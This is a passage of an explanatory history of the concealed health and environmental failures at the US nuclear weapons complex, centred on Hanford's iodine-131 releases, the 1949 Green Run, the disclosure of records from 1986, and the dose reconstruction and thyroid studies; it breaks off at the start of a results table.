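# Concealed Health and Environmental Failures in the Secret US Nuclear Weapons Complex

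## How was the nuclear weapons complex run, and who was allowed to check it?

Between 1943 and the late 1980s, the United States built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and exploded more than a thousand nuclear devices in tests. It did this through the weapons complex, a network of government-owned plants, laboratories and test sites run mostly by private companies under contract. The complex began during the Second World War as the Manhattan Project, the secret program to build an atomic bomb before Germany could, and grew quickly in the early 1950s as the arms race with the Soviet Union took hold. Secrecy rules covered nearly all of the work. They kept bomb designs from foreign governments, but they also helped keep Americans from learning that plants had released radioactive material over farmland, that waste had soaked into soil and groundwater, and that government doctors had run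 radiation experiments on people. Much of this became public only from 1986 onward.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian federal agency, took ownership of the weapons complex from the Army on January 1, 1947. Ownership passed to the Energy Research and Development Administration in 1975 and to the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977.

### The plants

The Department of Energy (1996), in *Closing the Circle on the Splitting of the Atom*, counted 16 major facilities at the peak, more than 100,000 contractor employees at any one time, and a total cost of about $300 billion in 1995 dollars. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Complex Cleanup* (1991), counted 14 because it drew the boundary a little differently. Five sites matter most for the history of concealment. The acreages and populations below are from *Complex Cleanup*.

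| Site | What it did | Contractors included | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanford, Washington | Made plutonium | General Electric, Rockwell, Westinghouse | 360,000 acres on the Columbia River, with 140,000 people living just downstream |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriched uranium; made uranium and ceramic bomb components | Union Carbide, Martin Marietta | 58,000 acres beside a city of 28,000 |
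| Rocky Flats, Colorado | Machined plutonium into bomb cores, or "triggers" | Dow Chemical, Rockwell, EG&G | 6,550 acres, with 80,000 people within 3 miles |
| Fernald, Ohio | Refined uranium and cast it into metal | National Lead of Ohio, Westinghouse | 1,450 acres in farming country near Cincinnati |
| Nevada Test Site | Exploded test devices | Reynolds Electric | 1,350 square miles of desert |

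A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both start as uranium ore. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Oak Ridge concentrated the uranium-235, eventually by forcing uranium gas through miles of filters. Workers at Hanford made plutonium by pushing slugs of uranium metal into a reactor, where neutrons turned a small part of the uranium into plutonium. They stored the spent slugs for a while, then dissolved them in acid at a separation plant to extract the plutonium. The Savannah River Site in South Carolina later did the same job. Rocky Flats shaped the plutonium, and the Pantex Plant in Texas assembled the warheads.

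Dissolving the slugs was the dirtiest step. It left 105 million gallons of intensely radioactive liquid across the complex, according to the Department of Energy, along with billions of gallons of weaker wastewater that the plants discharged to the ground. It also released radioactive gases, some of which escaped through the stack.

### From stack to child

Radioactive atoms are unstable, and each kind decays at its own fixed rate, giving off radiation as it does so. The half-life is the time in which half of any quantity decays. The curie measures how much radioactive material there is by how fast it decays: one curie is 37 billion decays a second. If a quantity starts with activity $A_0$ and has half-life $T$, the activity left after time $t$ is

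$$A(t) = A_0 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/T}$$

The isotope that matters most at Hanford is iodine-131, which has a half-life of 8.04 days. If a batch of fuel holds 1,000 curies of it when it leaves the reactor, roughly 32 curies remain after 40 days in storage, or about five half-lives, and about 1 curie remains after 80 days. Longer storage was therefore a safety measure, but it delayed plutonium deliveries.

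The harm from a release depends on dose, the radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, which scientists measure in grays or in the older unit, rads (1 gray is 100 rads). To work out a person's dose from the curies released at the stack, scientists have to trace the material through wind, weather and food. For iodine-131 the main route is milk. The iodine drifts downwind and settles on pasture, where a cow grazes over a wide patch each day and passes some of it into her milk. A family that keeps a cow drinks the milk within a day or two, before much of the iodine has decayed. The thyroid, a gland in the neck, needs iodine to make hormones and absorbs radioactive iodine as readily as ordinary iodine. Small children get the largest doses, partly because they drink a lot of milk but mostly because their thyroids are small, so the same energy is absorbed by less tissue. The National Academies,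 in an account of Hanford's history, report that researchers attributed over 90 percent of the radiation dose from the site to iodine-131.

Iodine-131's short half-life also meant that outsiders could no longer detect it with instruments a few months after a release. Anyone who wanted to know in 1986 what dose a child had received in 1945 needed the plant's own records of fuel, stacks and weather, and a model to convert them into doses. Scientists call the result a dose reconstruction, and only people with access to the records could produce one.

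### Secret from the moment of discovery

Physicists started the secrecy. Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how Leo Szilard and other scientists in the United States began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940, when the government's uranium committee had no interest in controls. One of those papers showed that graphite would work well inside a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. There was therefore a real case for secrecy, and the people who later ran the complex had some reason to think it had worked.

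Civilian science administrators also introduced compartmentalization, the rule that nobody learns more than a task requires, to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. The Army then applied it very strictly. The rule created risks even for the Army's own project. Quist mentions an allegation that it brought Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant close to an accidental chain reaction.

After the war, the U.S. Congress made the controls permanent in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. An early draft had tried to leave basic science free and restrict only technical information, but the drafters could not find a workable line between them. The final Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that fuel a bomb), and using that material to generate power. The only exception was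 data that the AEC decided it could publish without harming the common defense and security. Anyone who disclosed Restricted Data with reason to believe that it would injure the country or help a foreign one faced up to ten years in prison. If they intended that result, the maximum penalty was death. Contractors could not give employees access to the data until the FBI had investigated them and the AEC had approved them.

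Ordinarily, information becomes secret when an official reviews it and decides to classify it. Classification specialists call Restricted Data "born classified" because anything that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, without any such decision, even if a private citizen works it out independently. Quist points out that the government can remove information from this category but cannot add to it.

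On a plain reading, the definition covered many health records. A log of the iodine leaving a Hanford stack is arguably data on the production of fissionable material, and a careful foreign analyst might have used it to estimate how much plutonium the United States was making. A farmer would have learned from the same log what had landed on his pasture. The AEC could publish the log, but it had to actively decide to do so, and the log might embarrass the AEC itself. The Act set up a liaison committee that gave the War and Navy Departments a formal say in the control of weapons information, but health departments had no formal say.

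Congress rewrote the law in 1954, mainly to let private companies build and run nuclear power plants under AEC licenses. The new Act required the AEC to review Restricted Data continuously and release whatever it could publish "without undue risk", according to the U.S. Code's section on *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*. The AEC could now also move data into a different secret category, but the born-classified rule remained in force.

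### An owner that inspected itself

The 1946 Act made the AEC the sole owner of any plant that could produce enough material for a bomb. Companies that ran the plants had to send it reports, admit its inspectors and obey its safety rules. The Act divided the agency's work among research, production, engineering and military application divisions, but created no division for safety. It provided for research on protecting workers' health and let the AEC take material back from outside users who ignored its safety standards. But it gave no outside body the job of applying any standard to the AEC itself.

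Self-regulation probably looked like the only practical arrangement in 1946. Hardly anyone outside the project knew how to handle plutonium, and the secrecy rules made it a crime to teach many of the people who might have learned. Congress had also placed every civilian aim in the Act below the "paramount objective" of defense and security. But self-regulation meant that the officials responsible for production also decided how much to limit it for the sake of safety. The Office of Technology Assessment later named self-regulation among the causes of the contamination.

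The AEC asked for advice, and some of what it got was blunt. In April 1948 its 12-man Safety and Industrial Health Advisory Board reported that there were almost no regular measurements of stream pollution below the plants. It warned that continuing the current methods of waste disposal for decades would present "the gravest of problems". The Department of Energy, which reprinted these passages in 1996, says that the arms race took priority. The board had also expected that the AEC's operations would soon become public knowledge and be judged by public health officials, but that took nearly forty years.

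Congress oversaw the complex through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members could see secret material. In 1975 Congress broke up the AEC and gave commercial nuclear power to a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons plants, including Hanford's, went to the other successor agency, which both owned and regulated them, as the AEC had, so they still had no outside inspector.

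Contractors had little financial reason to press for outside checks. At Rocky Flats the government reimbursed the company for hours worked and materials bought, then added a profit that depended on subjective performance ratings. According to the Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History*, these contracts protected the companies "from most financial risks". The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 wrote part of that protection into law by letting the Atomic Energy Commission agree to cover public claims against its contractors after a nuclear accident. Under such terms a company lost little by spilling waste, though it also lost nothing by spending more on waste, since the government paid. National Lead ran the Fernald plant until 1985, but when the neighbors' lawsuit over the plant was settled in 1989, the Department of Energy paid the $78 million.

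For the first half of the period, there were few environmental regulators. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dates from 1970, the main federal law on hazardous waste from 1976, and the Superfund law on contaminated sites from 1980. DOE then maintained that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its plants from the hazardous waste law, a reading that a federal court rejected in 1984. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1991 that DOE had acknowledged the authority of the EPA and the states only gradually, over the previous five years. DOE still accepted that authority over cleanup only where hazardous materials were involved or the site was on the Superfund list. On worker safety, *Workers need protection*, in High Country News, described DOE as the only federal agency exempt from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, with the department and its contractors supposed to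 enforce the standards on themselves. State inspectors who were admitted to a plant would still have needed a security clearance to read Restricted Data.

### Classification and informal secrecy

Much information about the weapons complex stayed hidden without any law requiring it. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), created by President Clinton in January 1994, distinguished between classification and informal secrecy. Classification formally marks information as secret, with penalties for disclosure. Informal secrecy occurs when officials keep quiet about information that nobody has classified. ACHRE added that some facts were never hidden on purpose but were still inaccessible, for instance because they appeared in technical reports that hardly anyone could find or understand.

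Information was often kept from the public without being formally classified. ACHRE found that some of the AEC's deliberate releases of radioactive material in Nevada and Idaho were never classified, but that the public still did not know about some of them in advance. At Rocky Flats, staff discovered in 1959 that waste drums were leaking onto an open field, but the leak was not acknowledged until 1970, when wind spread contaminated soil around the Denver area.

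Officials did not always classify documents for security reasons. *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (Deseret News, 1994) quotes a 1947 AEC memo on human experiments that called for marking documents "secret" if they "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". ACHRE found early Cold War classification guidelines that also included instructions to protect the government's prestige. A secret stamp from those years is therefore weak evidence that a document's contents could have helped an enemy.

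The government published the basic story of the bomb project within days of using the bomb, in a book-length account called the Smyth Report, according to OSTI, DOE's technical information office. Other disclosures took more than forty years.

| Date | Event | When the public learned of it | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1942–1945 | The Manhattan Project builds the first atomic bombs | August 1945, in outline | OSTI |
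| From 1944 | Hanford releases iodine-131 while processing fuel | 1986, when documents on specific releases came out | National Academies |
| 1944 to the 1960s | Several hundred secret deliberate releases of radioactive material at various sites | One in 1986, twelve more in 1993, the rest after further searches | ACHRE |
| By 1947 | Researchers inject patients with plutonium | Wide notice in late 1993, with news reports on human radiation experiments; some experiments had appeared in medical journals much earlier | ACHRE |
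| 1947 | AEC memo calls for classifying papers on human experiments that might bring lawsuits | December 1994 | Deseret News |
| December 1949 | The "Green Run", a deliberate release at Hanford | 1986 | ACHRE |
| April 1952 | Rocky Flats begins production | The press reported the project in March 1951 and its link to atomic bombs in 1955 | Department of Energy |
| Until 1963 | Bomb tests in the open air | The explosions were impossible to hide; estimates of people's doses came much later | ACHRE |
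| 1959 | Leaking waste drums at Rocky Flats | 1970 | Department of Energy |
| 1989 | FBI and EPA agents raid Rocky Flats | 1989 | Department of Energy |

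## What did Hanford release, and who knew at the time?

Between December 1944 and the end of 1947, Hanford's two plutonium separation plants released about 685,000 curies of iodine-131 through their stacks. Hanford's radiation specialists knew about the iodine almost from the start and spent years measuring it on vegetation and in farm animals, but the families who owned the animals did not find out until 1986.

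### How dissolving fuel released iodine

Iodine-131 forms when uranium atoms split in a reactor. *Iodine-131 Releases From the Hanford Site, 1944 Through 1947* (Heeb 1993) used old plant records to trace it batch by batch. While a reactor runs, the iodine in each uranium slug builds up until it decays as fast as it forms. After that, the amount depends on the reactor's power, not on how long the slug has been inside. Once a group of slugs had spent long enough in the reactor, workers shut it down and pushed them out of the back into a deep pool of water. No new iodine formed there, and the iodine already in the slugs kept decaying.

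The slugs then went to a separation plant, where operators loaded them into a tank called a dissolver. They stripped off the aluminum jackets with sodium hydroxide, then added concentrated nitric acid, which dissolved the uranium and freed the gases trapped in it, including the iodine. The gas passed through a condenser on the tank's lid and out of a 200-foot stack. Heeb estimated that about 90 percent of the iodine escaped. About 86 percent left during dissolving and another 7.5 percent leaked through the building's ventilation during later steps, while 3 percent condensed inside the stack and ran back down.

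In the early years the stacks had no filters, so nearly all the iodine still in the fuel when workers dissolved it in acid went into the air. Health staff tried to schedule the dissolving for weather that would keep the gas off the ground near Hanford, but that only spread the iodine more thinly. The only way to release less was to store the fuel for longer. Fuel that cools for 30 days, roughly the minimum in those years, still holds about 7.5 percent of its iodine. During the war, the project's managers did not want to delay the plutonium by storing fuel longer.

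| Period | Iodine-131 released to the air (curies) | Highest month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 1944 | 2,100 | |
| 1945 | 555,000 | October: 92,000 |
| 1946 | 96,000 | May: 13,000 |
| 1947 | 32,000 | January: 6,200 |
| 1948–1972 | about 54,000 | |

The figures through 1947 are Heeb's. The last row is the 739,000 curies that the National Park Service gives for 1944 to 1972 in *The Green Run*, minus Heeb's total.

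By Heeb's monthly estimates, about 60 percent of the iodine released through 1947 left the stacks after August 1945, the month Japan surrendered. The two highest months were September and October 1945. Wartime urgency, the usual explanation for these releases, does not fit that timing very well.

By the last weeks of 1947 the plants were releasing fewer than 300 curies a month, less than a three-hundredth of the October 1945 figure, though Hanford still had no scrubbers. One of the three reactors had shut down in 1946, which helped a little, but most of the drop must have come from about two extra months of storage. Longer storage delays deliveries once, while the queue builds, and then plutonium production returns to its previous rate. The fix caused fairly little disruption, and if the pools had room, Hanford could probably have made much of the change in the fall of 1945.

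In 1948, Hanford began adding equipment to remove iodine from the gas on its way to the stack. Water scrubbers, which washed the gas, removed an estimated 90 percent of the iodine. Hanford later added "silver reactors", columns of ceramic pieces coated with silver nitrate, which caught 99 percent or more by turning the iodine into solid silver iodide. The silver reactors did not work reliably until 1951, according to *Source Term Subcommittee*, in which the Technical Steering Panel of the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project describes how outside scientists checked the release estimates. That may be why the releases after 1947 still add up to tens of thousands of curies.

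The estimates have grown as researchers found more records. In 1974 an engineer at a Hanford contractor put the 1945 release at 340,000 curies, so someone at the site had an estimate of roughly the right order of magnitude twelve years before the documents came out. The dose project's first estimate, in 1991, was 406,000 curies for the whole period through 1947. Researchers then found operating records that the site had moved to a warehouse, and Heeb used them to reconstruct the plants' operations day by day. His total was higher partly because the fuel had cooled for less time than the monthly averages suggested, and partly because he concluded that more of the iodine in each batch had escaped.

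### The river and the ground

Hanford's early reactors drew cooling water from the Columbia River, passed it through once, and returned it to the river after a short hold. Neutrons made minerals in the water radioactive, and damaged fuel slugs leaked radioactive material into it. The Technical Steering Panel attributed over 94 percent of the dose from the river to five radioactive substances: sodium-24, phosphorus-32, zinc-65, arsenic-76 and neptunium-239. River releases peaked in the mid-1960s, when eight of these reactors were running at much higher power than the original three. The panel judged that even then, people got far less radiation from the river than they had from airborne iodine in 1944–1947.

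In 1954 Herbert Parker, a senior Hanford manager, warned that it might be necessary to close parts of the river to public fishing. He and others at Hanford also noted that a closure could badly damage public relations. Another concern was that contamination figures would let an outsider work out how much plutonium Hanford was making. ACHRE found that, for these reasons, Hanford released no figures and no public warning about contaminated fish until many years later.

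Hanford's remaining releases went into the ground. When the fuel dissolved, most of the radioactive material stayed in the acid and became liquid waste, some of which reached groundwater. The dose project studied this route less because it exposed few people outside the site, but the waste has lasted much longer than the iodine-131. Columbia Riverkeeper (2026), an environmental group, argues that "cleanup" is the wrong word for work that amounts to "long-term nuclear waste management".

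Hanford's stacks also released iodine-129, which has a half-life of 15.7 million years. The fuel that Hanford processed over four decades contained only about 55 curies of it, but it stays in the soil around plant roots and washes out at about 1 percent a year. Two members of the Technical Steering Panel calculated a worst case in which all 55 curies went up the stack. In that case, the most exposed person, born in 1954 just east of the site, would by 1995 have received a thyroid dose slightly less than a third of the dose from natural background radiation over the same years.

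### Secret monitoring

DuPont, which operated Hanford during the war, proposed a practice evacuation to prepare for an accident. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, refused because it would cause "a complete breakdown in the security of the project".

Hanford's scientists were already sampling air, soil, water and plants over a wide area, but farm animals were harder to test in secret because the farmers would be present. In a letter years later, Hanford biologist Karl Herde described how he did it in 1946. Two security agents drove him to farms along the Yakima River and introduced him as Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture, an animal specialist testing an instrument that could measure livestock's "health and vigor". Every farmer cooperated. Herde held the probe over each animal's thyroid while the agents kept the farmer talking, and he noted the high readings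 when nobody was looking.

This is one man's recollection, but Herde was candid about the motives. He wrote that news of a regional iodine problem "would have had a tremendous public relations impact" and that other radioactive substances might have mattered to national defense. His account also shows that by 1946 Hanford's staff expected to find iodine in the thyroids of grazing animals. ACHRE accepted that even in 1949 the staff had not worked out that milk was the main way it reached children. Secrecy may have contributed to that gap in their knowledge, because outside experts on dairy cattle or children's health could not see the readings.

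After the AEC took over in 1947, its advisers told it that wartime levels of risk were "no longer appropriate". In 1948, the chairman of a new working group on stack gases wrote that, given how little anyone knew about the risks, "no limit short of zero should be considered satisfactory for the present". By 1949, Hanford had cut its daily iodine releases to about a thousandth of their wartime peak.

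The AEC also wrote a pamphlet for the public on how it handled radioactive waste. The Department of Defense objected that even a description of Hanford's methods for cleaning its gases might help the Soviet Union hide its own plants. On October 7, 1949, the AEC decided to publish it anyway. The pamphlet gave no figures, and the AEC hoped it would "dispel and allay possible latent hysteria". Eighteen days later, AEC representatives met the Air Force and General Electric, which then ran Hanford, and agreed to release radioactive gas from the site on purpose.

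### The Green Run

The Air Force had been responsible for detecting Soviet nuclear tests since 1947, and in September 1949 its sampling flights picked up debris from the first Soviet bomb. Jack Healy, who worked in Hanford's radiation safety group, the Health Instrument Divisions, found fallout from a recent nuclear test on an air filter he had set up on a nearby mountain. The United States now wanted to know how quickly the Soviets could make plutonium. Soviet plants, like Hanford, would have to dissolve fuel, which would release the radioactive gases iodine and xenon, and sensitive instruments might detect them.

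The Air Force had already practiced tracking gases from American plants. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, says that Air Force planes followed gases from Oak Ridge for up to 17 miles but lost Hanford's within 2 because Hanford's scrubbers were working. The crews had expected to follow the Hanford gas for several hundred miles, according to *New documents reveal story behind green run* (1992), an article in the anti-nuclear campaign bulletin Nuclear Monitor. The Air Force needed a dirtier source that resembled a Soviet plant whose operators were presumably in a hurry.

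Hanford's usual practice by 1949 was to let fuel cool for 90 to 100 days. For this test, operators shut down one reactor early on November 16, pushed about 1,000 slugs out the next day, and began dissolving them at 8 p.m. on December 2, a little over 16 days after the shutdown. They left the scrubbers off. Fuel that has cooled so briefly is "green", which gave the test its name. The fraction of the iodine that remains after 16 and 90 days is

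$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{16/8.04} \approx 0.25 \qquad\qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{90/8.04} \approx 0.0004$$

The green fuel therefore held nearly 600 times as much iodine as it would have after the normal wait. Working scrubbers would have caught about nine-tenths of the remaining iodine, so the shorter wait and the lack of working scrubbers together raised the release by a factor of nearly 6,000. With the normal wait and working scrubbers, the same fuel would have released one or two curies.

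The planners had strict weather requirements. They wanted a temperature inversion, in which warmer air sits on top of cold air, to keep the gas low enough for a plane to follow. They also wanted no rain, fog or low cloud, light to moderate wind from the west or southwest, and enough mixing to dilute the gas before it reached the ground. These conditions seldom occur together in the Columbia Basin in late fall. Michele Gerber, a historian of the site, recounts in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Environmental Studies* that defense officials waited two or three weeks for a clear day and never got one. Officials could not wait indefinitely once the slugs were out of the reactor, because the iodine they needed was decaying by about 8 percent a day.

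Accounts differ on who gave the go-ahead. Healy said that he made the decision on the evening of December 2, although the weather was not what the plan called for, and he recalled no pressure from the Air Force. Contractor officials who had run the test gave GAO two versions. In one, the contractor's people judged the weather acceptable, and in the other, the AEC had not wanted to proceed and the Air Force overruled it. GAO reported both without choosing between them.

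The iodine release lasted from about 9 p.m. until shortly after noon the next day, a Saturday. The wind shifted during the test and carried gas over populated areas. The plume then stayed in the local area for several days until a storm front pushed it toward the north-northeast. Even so, a plane detected the gas more than 100 miles away, and the operators argued in their report that good weather might have extended the detection range tenfold. But contamination had settled on the monitoring equipment and in the laboratories, so the staff had trouble distinguishing radioactivity in the environment from radioactivity on their instruments.

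The Green Run seems to have produced little useful intelligence. ACHRE found no mention of it in the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work. A 1952 AEC report on intelligence techniques mentioned it only in a list of times a particular instrument had been used. The AEC relied instead on Hanford's routine environmental surveys for advice on spotting a plutonium plant.

### Why the estimates differ

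The planners predicted a release of almost 4,000 curies of iodine-131. Hanford's environmental report for December 1949 also gave about 4,000, perhaps because its author used the prediction. The operators' full report of May 1950 gave 7,780, which most later accounts round to 8,000. In 1992 Maurice Robkin, a nuclear engineer who chaired the panel's subcommittee on releases, calculated 11,000, and a document that surfaced later suggested 9,000 was closer.

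The disagreement stems from a failed measurement. During the test, operators drew stack gas into flasks of liquid meant to absorb the iodine. The readings were about a hundred times lower than expected, so the operators discarded them and used liquid that had condensed in the sampling pipe instead. They did not explain how they calculated a total from that liquid.

Robkin started from the xenon, which they had measured better. He found that they had misjudged how much current a given amount of xenon would produce in their detector, and he recalculated the xenon release as 16,000 curies. When the gases escaped, the fuel held about 0.8 curies of iodine for each curie of xenon, and he estimated that 85 percent of that iodine got out of the stack:

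$$16{,}000 \times 0.8 \times 0.85 \approx 11{,}000 \text{ curies}$$

With the later correction to 9,000 curies, the panel put the true figure between 3,600 and 14,400 with 95 percent confidence. All the published estimates fall within that range, so their differences matter less than they seem to. It is less clear why the recorded release was twice the planned one. The operators titled their report "Dissolving of Twenty Day Metal", so the planners may have assumed the fuel would cool for 20 days, but that would explain only about a third more iodine.

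ACHRE thought the Green Run was almost certainly Hanford's largest single-day release. It made up only about 1 percent of the total. In October 1945 the plants averaged about 3,000 curies a day, so ordinary production then released as much as the Green Run every three days.

### What the monitors found and what residents heard

Dozens of Hanford staff collected plants, animals and water after the test. According to ACHRE, readings on vegetation were up to 400 times the permanent concentration Hanford allowed, a limit meant to prevent injury to livestock. The National Park Service gives a figure of 600 times the tolerable amount at Kennewick, just south of the site. According to GAO, the places that temporarily exceeded Hanford's vegetation limit included Yakima, Spokane, the Blue Mountains and The Dalles, in Oregon. The highest readings in animal thyroids were about 80 times the limit of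 4 microcuries per kilogram.

Hanford had set these limits for persistent contamination, whereas the iodine was decaying quickly. Even so, a reading of 400 times the limit would have taken about ten weeks to fall below it through radioactive decay alone. The highest vegetation readings on GAO's map came from Richland, where many of Hanford's scientists lived. Those readings were about 16 times the level at which the EPA, in guidance from 1990, advised authorities to consider keeping food off the market after an accident.

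Participants in the test told GAO that it was well within the radiation standards of the day. GAO could not find any limit from that time on internal doses from radioactive iodine, which were the doses that mattered here, or any sign that anyone had estimated residents' doses. Parker wrote in his report for December 1949 that the risk to personnel had been "negligible". But he also wrote that contamination had come close enough to significant levels, and had differed enough from the forecasts, that his radiation safety staff "would resist a proposed repetition of the tests". Healy said decades later that Parker would have objected strongly beforehand if he had known about milk.

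Nobody warned the residents before the release or told them about it afterward.

### How the story came out

Karen Dorn Steele, a reporter at the *Spokesman-Review* in Spokane, began writing in 1984 about cancers among farm families across the river from Hanford. She requested the site's old environmental reports under the Freedom of Information Act. So did the Environmental Policy Institute in Washington, D.C., and the Hanford Education Action League, a citizens' group known as HEAL. The dispute went to court, and in February 1986 the Department of Energy began to release the documents. It eventually released tens of thousands of pages, according to the CDC's *HTDS Guide*, a public explainer for the thyroid study that followed.

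The department did not point anyone to the Green Run. Steele and members of HEAL started with the 1940s because that seemed the logical place to begin. At first, she recalled, they did not know what the emission figures meant. Then Tim Connor of HEAL passed a 1949 monitoring report across the table. It contained a drawing of an iodine plume that covered Richland and Walla Walla and reached Spokane. Two of the Health Instrument Divisions' regular reports mentioned a production run with "green" fuel, but the full account of the test was still secret.

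Getting that account took years of further requests. In May 1989, HEAL obtained most of the operators' 1950 report. In 1991 the Air Force released more sections, one of which mentioned "previous tests". HEAL asked about those tests, and in August 1992 the Air Force declassified most of the report on the flights over Oak Ridge and Hanford. The Department of Energy's office in Oak Ridge still refused to give that report to local residents, although anyone in Washington State could read it. In 1993 GAO found that the Air Force was withholding several passages of the 1950 report on the grounds that publishing them could compromise its missions. GAO staff read the passages and found nothing about radiation weapons or experiments on people. ACHRE's inquiries then led to the release of more of the report.

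The Green Run may not have been the first deliberate release. Nuclear Monitor, drawing on the *Spokesman-Review*, reports that documents declassified in 1987 indicate the Army released several hundred curies of iodine at Hanford in December 1944 to see how far the wind would carry it. The detailed records had been lost or destroyed.

### What a security reason could have covered

The Air Force had a good reason to hide the purpose of the Green Run. If the Soviets had learned how the United States meant to find their plutonium plants, they could have let their fuel cool longer or put filters on their stacks. ACHRE accepted this argument.

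The case for hiding how much iodine Hanford released is weaker. Someone who knew the amount could try to calculate plutonium production from it, but would also need to know how long the fuel had cooled and how well the filters worked. An eight-day error in the cooling time alone would put the answer off by a factor of two. In 1991 the dose project's researchers had the monthly tonnage and average cooling times, and their iodine estimate was still about 40 percent lower than Heeb's. Exact figures for releases to the river would probably have revealed more about production, because the neutrons that produce plutonium also make the cooling water radioactive.

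Neither argument applies to a plain warning. Hanford could have closed part of the river to fishing without publishing any measurements. Officials might have answered that any warning would prompt questions, and that a sudden alert in December 1949 could have tipped off Soviet intelligence. ACHRE said it was not equipped to judge whether the Green Run allowed for a warning. A warning that night would also have done limited good, because it would not have told parents to stop giving their children fresh milk. But scientists understood the danger from milk soon afterward, and from then on families and their doctors could have used the information, even though the iodine was long gone.

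The security argument also weakened with time. In the 1950s Hanford replaced the process that had produced the 1945 releases, so by the 1980s the old stack figures described obsolete plants. Yet when Steele and the citizens' groups went to court for the monitoring reports, the government argued, as she remembers it, that releasing them "might give away the secret of the bomb", though it released them six months later.

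## Did the Hanford releases make people ill?

The Hanford releases may have made people ill, but nobody has been able to detect any effect. The largest study examined about 3,440 people born in the 1940s near Hanford or in counties farther north, and found no more thyroid disease among those with high estimated doses than among those with low ones. Yet children who took in iodine-131 after the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine later had far more thyroid cancer than normal. The argument over Hanford is mostly about how large an effect the study could have missed, which depends on doses that researchers had to estimate half a century later.

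### Estimating the doses

After the documents came out in 1986, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) convened a panel of independent scientists, who recommended estimating people's doses and finding out whether a study of thyroid disease was feasible. The first recommendation led to the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project. The Department of Energy initially paid for the project, and Battelle, which ran the department's laboratory at Hanford, did the scientific work. This was awkward for a project meant to win back public trust. According to the CDC, deans of research universities in Washington and Oregon chose the steering panel that directed the work, and the CDC took over its management in 1993.

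The project reconstructed the iodine's path from the stack to the child's thyroid. Hardly anyone had measured iodine-131 in the region's environment in the 1940s, so most steps relied on models. The CDC later asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to examine the thyroid study that used the project's dose estimates. Most of the doubts in the table come from the Council's *Review of the HTDS Draft Final Report*, including its closing chapter, *Summary of Responses to CDC's Questions*.

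| Step | Basis of the estimate | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release from the stack | Plant operating records | Critics' corrections, if all valid, would raise the 1944–1957 total by about 30 percent |
| Spread by wind | Weather records and a model covering 75,000 square miles | Very few measurements from the 1940s to check it against |
| Deposition on pasture | A model that drew on readings from sagebrush | Sagebrush is not grass, and the model may have left out iodine that rain washed onto pasture |
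| Grass to milk | The fraction of a cow's iodine that passes into her milk | About twice as high as in other studies, which would make doses too high |
| Milk to child | Parents' memories, or default values | The memories were 40 to 50 years old |
| Child to thyroid | Standard figures for each age | Real children differ in thyroid size and iodine uptake |

Each step multiplies the one before it, so the errors compound. If the errors are independent, the overall spread follows from the spreads $g_i$ of the separate steps:

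$$\ln g_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{(\ln g_1)^2 + (\ln g_2)^2 + \dots}$$

Here $g$ is the geometric standard deviation, the factor by which an estimate is typically too high or too low. If each of five steps is typically off by a factor of 1.4, the total is typically off by a factor of about 2.1.

The project's computer program accounted for this uncertainty by calculating each person's dose 100 times. Each run used a new set of plausible values for the release, the weather and the other uncertain quantities, and applied that set to everyone. The thyroid researchers used the median of the 100 results as a person's dose. The geometric standard deviation, which measures how widely a person's 100 results were spread, averaged 2.18 among their participants. For someone with a median dose of 97 milligrays (a milligray is a thousandth of a gray), that implies a 95 percent range of about 21 to 450 milligrays.

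The median dose in the thyroid study was 97 milligrays. The mean was 174 milligrays, or about 17 rads, and the highest was 2,823. Only 24 people had estimates above 1,000. The researchers chose the group partly for its high exposure, so these figures overstate the dose a typical resident of the region received. Where the project could test the estimates, the Council found them accurate to within a factor of two or three, which it considered normal for this kind of work.

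### Who took part in the thyroid study

Congress ordered the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study in 1988, and the CDC contracted the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle to run it. Davis, Kopecky and colleagues (2002), in *Hanford Thyroid Disease Study Final Report*, started from birth records, the only unbiased list of potentially exposed people they could find. They selected 5,199 people born between 1940 and 1946 to mothers living in seven counties of eastern Washington. The cohort was very young during the heaviest releases, at the age when the thyroid is most sensitive to radiation. Four of the counties were near or downwind of the site. The other three, Okanogan, Ferry and Stevens, lie well to the north and added people with low doses to the cohort.

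Nearly five decades later, it took the researchers years to trace these people, but they confirmed what had happened to 94 percent of them. They found 4,350 alive, in every state except Rhode Island, and 3,447 of those came to a clinic. The final analysis included 3,440. The program could calculate doses for 3,191 of them, but not for the other 249, who had never lived inside the model's boundary between 1944 and 1957.

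The researchers preferred to get each child's history from the mother. They mailed families a booklet to help them remember the 1940s, then asked by telephone where the child had lived, where the family got its milk and how much of it the child drank. Thirty-eight percent of participants had no parent or other relative to ask, so the researchers used what the participants themselves knew and filled the gaps with default values.

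At the clinic, two doctors separately felt each participant's thyroid without knowing the participant's dose. Participants also had an ultrasound scan and blood tests. Doctors took needle samples from 259 people with suspicious lumps. The Council criticized much else in the study but called the quality of this part excellent.

### What the study found

Davis and colleagues tested whether the share of people with each disease rose with dose. The slope in the table is the estimated change in that share, in percentage points, for each extra gray. They widened the 95 percent confidence intervals to allow for the number of outcomes they tested.

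| Outcome | Cases (with a calculated dose) | Slope per gray | 95% interval |
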